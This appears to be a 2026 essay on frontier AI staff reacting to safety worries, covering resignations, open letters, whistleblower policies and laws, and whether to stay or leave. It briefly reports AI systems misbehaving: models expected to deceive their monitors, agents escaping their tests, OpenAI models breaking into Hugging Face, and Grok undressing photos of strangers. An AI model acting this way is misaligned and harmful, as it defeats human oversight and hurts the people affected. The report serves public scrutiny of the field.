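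One fair objection to the comparison is that airlines became safe partly by investigating crashes. Reactor designers also know what a meltdown is and can work backwards from it, whereas AI developers often discover a kind of misbehaviour only when a model displays it. Someone who favours iterative deployment could say that no amount of planning would have revealed it. Robinson would presumably reply that airlines don't test new aircraft with passengers on board. His argument is strongest for failures that must not happen even once, and the companies' own frameworks already require safeguards against those before release. It gives less reason to hold back a model whose worst likely failure is an embarrassing answer.

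### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

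Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. If he is right about Anthropic, teaching developers more about the danger may not slow them down, because people who are frightened of a technology can decide that they should be the ones to build it.

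Two current employees publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was right that staff believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees are more concerned.

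Hubinger confirmed what Coxon had said about staff beliefs, but that doesn't mean he agreed that Anthropic is irresponsible. He judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. A person can consistently approve the release of this year's model and fear the one that will exist in five years. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with the 2022 AI Impacts survey, in which the typical researcher gave a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic because it covers only ten years, while the survey question had no such limit.

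### Models that staff doubt anyone can release

Coxon and Hubinger were mostly talking about future systems. By 24 November, when Axios published Mills's report, based on more than two dozen sources, some employees had the same fears about models their companies had already trained.

The sources told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic staff were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only internally. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would stop working. Insiders disagreed about whether the problem was fixable, so the word "ever" in Axios's headline, which called the models too powerful to ever release, reflects only one side of that disagreement.

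An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports this for loss of control, but the claim is much less true of misuse. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Some sources favoured a compromise in which companies keep their most capable models internal and offer customers products for particular fields, such as science. That would make misuse harder, but a company would still have to control the model behind the products.

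Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. This seems to contradict what Marks said about senior staff, but he may have meant experienced researchers rather than executives. An executive can also be very worried and still feel unable to stop while a rival continues.

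The number of sources is large for a news story but small compared with the two companies' workforces, which run into the thousands. Some of the sources worked outside the companies, and Mills gives no number to support the claim that "many employees" no longer believe the models can be safely released.

### Misuse or loss of control

Most of this testimony is about loss of control, and much less of it concerns misuse.

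| Account | Main fear | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who spoke to Gladstone, 2024 | Poor containment, and theft by skilled attackers | Both |
| Leike, 2024 | Systems smarter than people, with too little research on controlling them | Loss of control |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Too little monitoring of models during tests | Mostly loss of control |
| Five people who spoke to Reuters, 2026 | Outsiders obtaining OpenAI's technology | Misuse, through theft |
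| Robinson, 2026 | Agents that escape their tests | Loss of control, though his reasoning also covers misuse |
| Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, 2026 | Superhuman systems that nobody knows how to align | Loss of control |
| Staff described by Mills, 2026 | Models that deceive the people monitoring them | Loss of control |

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly.

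The complaints about xAI had more to do with everyday misuse. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) notes that two of the company's co-founders announced in February 2026 that they were leaving, and that Elon Musk reorganised it. That month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship and wanted the Grok chatbot to be more unhinged. Both were anonymous, but their accounts fit Grok's public behaviour a few weeks earlier, when it was altering photos of strangers to undress them at users' request.

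Staff at other companies may be dissatisfied with how their employers handle misuse, even if the best-known accounts don't show it. Many of those accounts come from people who worked on alignment, so they focus on alignment. People who block scams and abusive images may have complaints of their own, but these are unlikely to get wide coverage.

### Accounts that describe the culture approvingly

Calvin French-Owen, an experienced software founder, worked at OpenAI for about a year and published a mostly admiring account in July 2025, shortly after leaving. He helped build Codex, the company's coding agent, which went from first code to launch in seven weeks, and he described late nights and working most weekends. He said that good ideas came from below, leaders rose by having and carrying out such ideas, and people started work without waiting for permission. He wrote that everybody he met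 was trying to do the right thing.

French-Owen thought that OpenAI did more about safety than its critics supposed. Most of the safety work he saw dealt with practical risks, including abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less dealt with AI seeking power. He wished the company would publish more of this work. His favourable account is one of the few from insiders that deal mainly with misuse.

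French-Owen and Robinson are probably describing the same habit. Launching a product in seven weeks impresses an engineer who has watched large firms take a year over less, but it alarms the person who has to write the safety report. French-Owen worked on one product and wrote a year before the breach, so his account is good evidence of how product teams felt about speed but poor evidence of how OpenAI tested its most dangerous models. Another reader of his account objected that companies that call themselves meritocratic often have informal hierarchies that insiders fail to notice.

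Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a long-standing champion of open models, defended release more bluntly, telling the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, which gives its models away, was gloomier. Representing the company at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said he was positive about the technology but expected its effect on society to be negative, mainly because of lost jobs. Many researchers have similarly said in surveys that AI carries both high risks and high benefits.

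These people may be closer to the typical employee than Coxon is. Axios reported in February 2026, during a run of resignations, that most people at the leading companies remained optimistic about steering the technology without serious damage to society. Axios didn't give a basis for this claim, and its report came before the breach, the pauses and most of the year's warnings.

### Why staff accept a release or resist it

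Several former employees say they joined because of the danger. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes their goal as preparing for the possibility that the company would succeed in building AGI. Rosie Campbell told colleagues when she left in 2024 that the mission of safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her, according to Futurism. Someone with that motive can put up with a release they dislike, because the company has to survive to do the good they hope for. The same motive can make them resign once they stop believing the company is pursuing the mission.

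Fear of rivals affects individuals much as it affects companies. Hinton said he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. An employee can reason the same way about their own job, since a replacement might care less about safety. This reasoning may be correct for each person and still keep a team working on something most of its members would rather delay. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

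Some staff also believe that developers learn to make models safe by releasing and improving them. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just repeated this idea, but he also called it risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves, and he favoured slowing down. A person can therefore believe that progress helps safety and still want it to be slower. Robinson is unusual among the critics in attacking the belief itself.

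Trust in colleagues seems to matter more than the public debate suggests. When OpenAI created its profit-making arm in 2019, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there, was worried at first but reassured that so many others had raised the same concern. He wrote that it was ultimately a matter of culture. He left in October 2024. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he said he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI offered to support his work. His exit helped prompt Campbell's a few weeks later. If careful people stay partly because other careful people are there, each resignation makes the next more likely, and a company can lose much of its internal opposition without firing anyone.

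Money is the motive people most often attribute to others. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, the great majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. Platformer points out that their shares would be worth millions if the company became more commercial. But they may also have made the threat because they liked Altman, distrusted a board that had explained very little, or wanted to keep their jobs. Staff rarely say they accepted a release because of their shares, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The financial motive became harder to ignore in 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

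People who resist a release usually give a more specific reason than those who accept one. The two emailers had seen tests without enough monitoring, Robinson had watched 12 launches, and Leike lacked computing power. Most of them had tried, or say they had tried, to change things from inside before they complained in public. This may be why few ask for a permanent ban. They mostly want time and resources, which a company in a race finds hardest to give.

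### Who speaks and who stays silent

If employees with doubts about a company are more likely to resign, former staff can overstate the level of concern there and current staff can understate it. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers on AGI safety had left, leaving about 16. Suppose 20 of the original 30 had serious doubts about the company, and all 14 who left were among those 20. A journalist who interviewed only the people who left would find that 100% had doubts, while a survey of those who stayed would find 38% (6 of 16), compared with 67% of the original group. Nobody knows how many of the researchers actually had doubts.

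It is also hard to judge the motives of individual employees who leave. Someone who still holds shares has a financial reason to protect the company's reputation, so their criticism deserves more weight than criticism from someone who has sold everything. ifanr reports that after Robinson's essay, some readers demanded that anyone who resigns on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed in. Disclosure would help readers judge that person's incentives, but not whether they are right. A former employee may also want to explain away years of work on something they now condemn, or to promote a new organisation. People in a booming industry change jobs often, so some departures aren't evidence of a problem at the company, even though Gizmodo compares leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers.

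Anonymous sources can describe current events without losing their jobs, and the *Times* reporters could check their sources' accounts against the emails. Readers usually have to trust that the journalist weighed each source's motives. They also can't tell whether the same few people spoke to several newspapers. If so, five reports would contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

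Staff have real reasons to stay anonymous. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, said it mattered a great deal what kind of information was involved, though he did not argue that safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets. Outsiders don't know what the information was, so they can't tell whether OpenAI punished a leak that any company would punish or discouraged people from reporting danger. In either case, the dismissals might lead nervous colleagues to keep quiet.

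Current staff who speak under their own names are often the least free to be candid. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of those who confided in the company feared losing influence over later decisions if they went public. Criticism from named current staff is much stronger evidence than praise, which is weak because an employer has no reason to discourage it. Hubinger and Marks had jobs to protect when they backed Coxon, and Anthropic was weeks from selling shares. They might still have had reasons of their own, since a safety researcher's work looks more important when the danger is greater, but a claim is hard to dismiss when a man who has resigned and two managers who have stayed agree on it.

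## Petitions, open letters and channels for dissent

When a researcher resigns in protest, outsiders can't tell how many colleagues agree. A petition gives them a minimum count, because some people who agree won't sign. It measures support only for the exact text, which organisers often word loosely to attract more names. An employee worried about one product is more likely to need a company hotline or a whistleblower law than a petition.

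### Google staff and the Pentagon

In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. Google's leaders resisted at first, and several employees resigned. The company then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The protest remains the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's decision about who may use its technology. Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

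A year later the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. It was also asking Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of those two companies urged their leaders to refuse as well. They thought the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear of being undercut by its rival. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Staff at each company can see from the public signatures what staff at the other think, but neither chief executive can tell from them what the other will sign.

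The letter had over 450 signatures when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* appeared, and about half the signers had given their names. By 28 February, 573 people from Google and 93 from OpenAI had signed, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 in March.

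Neither company did what the signers wanted. OpenAI made a deal that allowed all lawful uses. After protests from staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff probably contributed to this response, but nobody can separate their influence from the customers'.

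In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work (Quartz, 2026), but Google still signed a contract with the Pentagon. The contract describes mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as unintended uses. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to avoid those uses. One lawyer who studied the terms thought Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Hosted access is supposed to let a developer keep control of a system after release, but Google seems to have given up much of that control.

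Several things had changed since 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they once used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. But the protest was also smaller. Its 573 signers were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The three thousand who signed over Maven would be 1.5% of today's workforce, and they were a larger share of the smaller workforce in 2018. Google's refusal in 2026 therefore doesn't show that a protest on the scale of Maven would have failed.

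The numbers also look small compared with the 31% of machine learning researchers who said in the 2019 survey that they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. The groups and the kinds of work differ, but it would be unwise to treat the 31% as a forecast of how many would do so.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder. The signers' one request was for the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were mainly worried that AI systems would soon do most AI research, and that progress would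 then become too fast for humans to control.

The statement is about the pace of development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it does not call for any company to slow down now. It also does not call for anyone to withhold a product, so an engineer could sign it and still launch a voice-cloning app without contradiction. Among the signers' comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, only one, from Micah Carroll of OpenAI, mentions misuse.

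Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with co-founders including Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list that evening. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. The latest exact count comes from Willison, who found 1,324 on 2 August, and in September Nolan still gave the total as more than 1,300.

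| Statement and date of count | Employer | Signatures | Approximate headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February | Google | 573 | 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.3% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 28 February | OpenAI | 93 | under 10,000 | at least 0.9% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
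| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July | Google | 191 | 200,000 (all of Alphabet) | 0.1% |

The July headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI are rough because they come from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation that puts Google's share at 1.9%, using a LinkedIn figure of 10,219 employees. That figure can't cover the whole company, and some of the Google signers work elsewhere at Google, for example in its cloud business. The true share among researchers who build Gemini is probably well above 0.1%, but the list doesn't include enough information to calculate it.

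Anthropic's share is less impressive given that its chief executive had signed the statement and the company had announced its support. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore not an act of dissent at either company.

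A signature on a petition is weaker evidence of the signer's own views when the employer endorses the petition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's staff are seriously worried about AI. Management endorses a petition, and 20% of the worried staff sign it, along with 10% of the others, who see no harm in it. Two thirds of the signers are then worried. If management had opposed the petition, perhaps 5% of the worried staff and 0.5% of the others would have signed. The petition would have had less than a fifth as many signers, but 91% of them would have been worried. By this reasoning, the signatures of the 93 OpenAI employees who signed in February may be better evidence of individual conviction than those of the 330 who signed in July.

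The anonymous signatures fit the same pattern. About half of the signers withheld their names in February, when they were opposing a deal their employers wanted, compared with 24% in July. The 267 people who still wanted anonymity in July are harder to explain, because their bosses had mostly welcomed the statement. Some may have worried about future employers, or about a government that was restricting AI companies at the time.

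Far fewer staff have signed a stronger text. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. By November, six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai did sign. Events over the next nine months must explain part of the jump from 15 names to more than a thousand, but the difference in wording surely explains a lot of it.

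Mowshowitz admires that wording because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether to slow down yet, and the signers did disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, thought phrases such as "may need the option to buy time" were too weak for a threat to human survival. Mowshowitz and Soares are probably both right, since readers would have learned more about each signer from a blunter text, but fewer people would have signed it.

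### Company channels for raising a concern

An employee who objects to a release usually raises the concern inside the company first. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised and republished in January 2026, lets staff report problems to a manager, human resources, or the compliance and legal teams. OpenAI (2026) says it has also had an anonymous telephone and web line since April 2024, before former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. The policy bans retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

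That exception matters because a worried engineer's evidence is often a test result the company considers secret. The engineer has to know whether the law protects a disclosure before making it, and a wrong guess could end their career. OpenAI's announcement says some reports may go to the board's audit committee, but it doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, the committee with the power to stop a release.

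In 2024, Anthropic promised its staff that they could anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the officer in charge of that policy. The Information wrote that OpenAI's revised policy followed similar steps by Anthropic and might put pressure on other companies to do the same.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, had been asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In *Call on AI Companies*, from the summer of 2025, it complained that five of the six companies it had examined did not. OpenAI was the exception, and AIWI thought it had published its policy only because of public pressure. None of the major companies published figures on how many reports they received or what came of them. Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or trust their employer's procedures. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using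 them rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower nonprofit may trust their employers less than most employees do.

The companies already claimed to have internal channels and protection from retaliation. Some supported AIWI's campaign, but one, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI, Anthropic and others also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. It is reasonable to worry about what a whistleblower might disclose, but that is a poor reason to keep a whistleblowing policy secret, since competitors gain nothing from knowing whom employees can call.

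### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law with whistleblower protections for AI. It covers frontier developers' employees who assess or manage critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company if they have good reason to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

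This fits a researcher who finds that a model helps with pathogens. It would do little for a product engineer who finds that an app can copy a stranger's voicemail greeting, because the engineer's job probably isn't covered and the fraud is too small to qualify. General employment law may still protect someone who reports an actual crime or regulatory breach.

The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects people who report breaches of many EU laws if they learned of the breaches through work, and it requires companies with at least 50 workers to run internal reporting channels. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. AIWI believes several AI companies' policies violate the directive, but it offered the details only in private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

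US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would require AI companies to set up internal channels. It was still a proposal when AIWI described it in early 2026. Existing federal rules forbid retaliation against people who report violations of the law, but, as AIWI explains, many AI risks don't violate any law. An employee who reports that a company has ignored its own safety framework may have no protection unless the company has given staff a right they can enforce in court.

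AIWI has also compiled six cases of named whistleblowers at technology companies. All six tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. The case most relevant to misuse is that of Shane Jones, who warned Microsoft that its image generator, Copilot Designer, would produce violent and sexualised pictures. He later wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market.

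Six successes out of six cases don't show how often warnings succeed, because AIWI chose which of the more than 70 cases it reviewed to publish, and a warning that changed nothing is less likely to become known at all. Its other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists. In one of them, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have leaked to the press.

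A survey of frontier company staff could show how common such fears are. AIWI has built one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle reports. AIWI promises to publish a report, but its survey page gives no results and still invites people to take part. AIWI also promises on the page that the survey collects no metadata, but then says it will monitor metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors, an inconsistency that nervous employees may well notice.

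### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he admits that he played down the dangers for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work is failing to slow the race. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win the race because only it will behave morally.

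Bengio also hopes some of them will join organisations like LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, but people who take his advice also have somewhere to go. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for the evaluator METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He hopes outside checks will change the companies' incentives.

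The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known case against a general exodus in *Against SURA* (2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause, but wants a backup plan in case governments fail to agree on one. In that plan, the most careful companies stay ahead, then use their lead to do safety research just before building superintelligence. An exodus would damage this plan because those companies need good safety teams to do the research.

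Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom would object to a reckless launch. If 50 of those objectors leave, the company loses 5% of its workforce and slows down only a little, but the share of objectors among the remaining employees falls by almost half, from 10% to 5.3%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a backup plan is needed but thinks public resignations raise the alarm effectively and could even improve the backup plan's chances. The calculation does leave out these effects. If 50 departures persuade a government to act, or encourage those who remain to speak, the company may end up more careful even with fewer objectors on staff. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that in practice it amounts to what less scrupulous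 people in the industry already want, which is for the supposed good guys to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

There is some evidence that staff who stay can influence their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to backing bills in Illinois and California. Top researchers are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so employers are keen to keep them. But executives were also responding to political pressure and safety incidents, and OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology. These concessions were all political, and none involved researchers stopping a product because of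 what users might do with it.

People may also overestimate how much they can influence a company from inside because working there is the more comfortable choice. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, describes how funders, mentors and prestigious fellowships draw safety researchers towards the companies, and how junior researchers hesitate to criticise a possible employer. He thinks too few people apply pressure from outside, though he doesn't think everyone should leave.

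Most of this debate is about superintelligence, and the case for staying or quitting may be different for misuse. Someone who blocks scams on a hosted model protects people every day, and if they quit, the model stays online with weaker defences. A researcher who makes the next model more capable has a harder time showing that the public is better off if they stay.

### A pledge that depends on others

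*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, is meant to solve the problem that one person's departure achieves little. Each researcher would promise to stop working to make AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if a set number of people at every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Organisers would keep the names secret until enough people had joined. Until then, they would publish a running total for each company without naming the company.

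The pledge removes the fear of stopping alone, and it would be better evidence than a petition because signers would be promising to make a sacrifice. A mass threat can work. When OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman, he was back within days. But those employees all worked for one company, wanted one simple thing, and had job offers from Microsoft.

The pledge lacks those advantages. Organisers would have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that signers worked at a frontier company, and according to the proposal there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Signers could lose their jobs, and many aren't US citizens. Someone on an H-1B work visa who is dismissed has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences than losing their jobs.

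Requiring every company to take part is also very demanding. The proposal lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 70% chance of reaching the required number, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 8% (0.7⁷). Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises that to 17%. Even these figures look too high, because Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was missing from "Pacing the Frontier", which didn't ask its signers to give up anything.

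Even if enough people joined, nothing would force them to keep their promise. One commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still needed their researchers, but that the time when a walkout could have a major effect might be ending.
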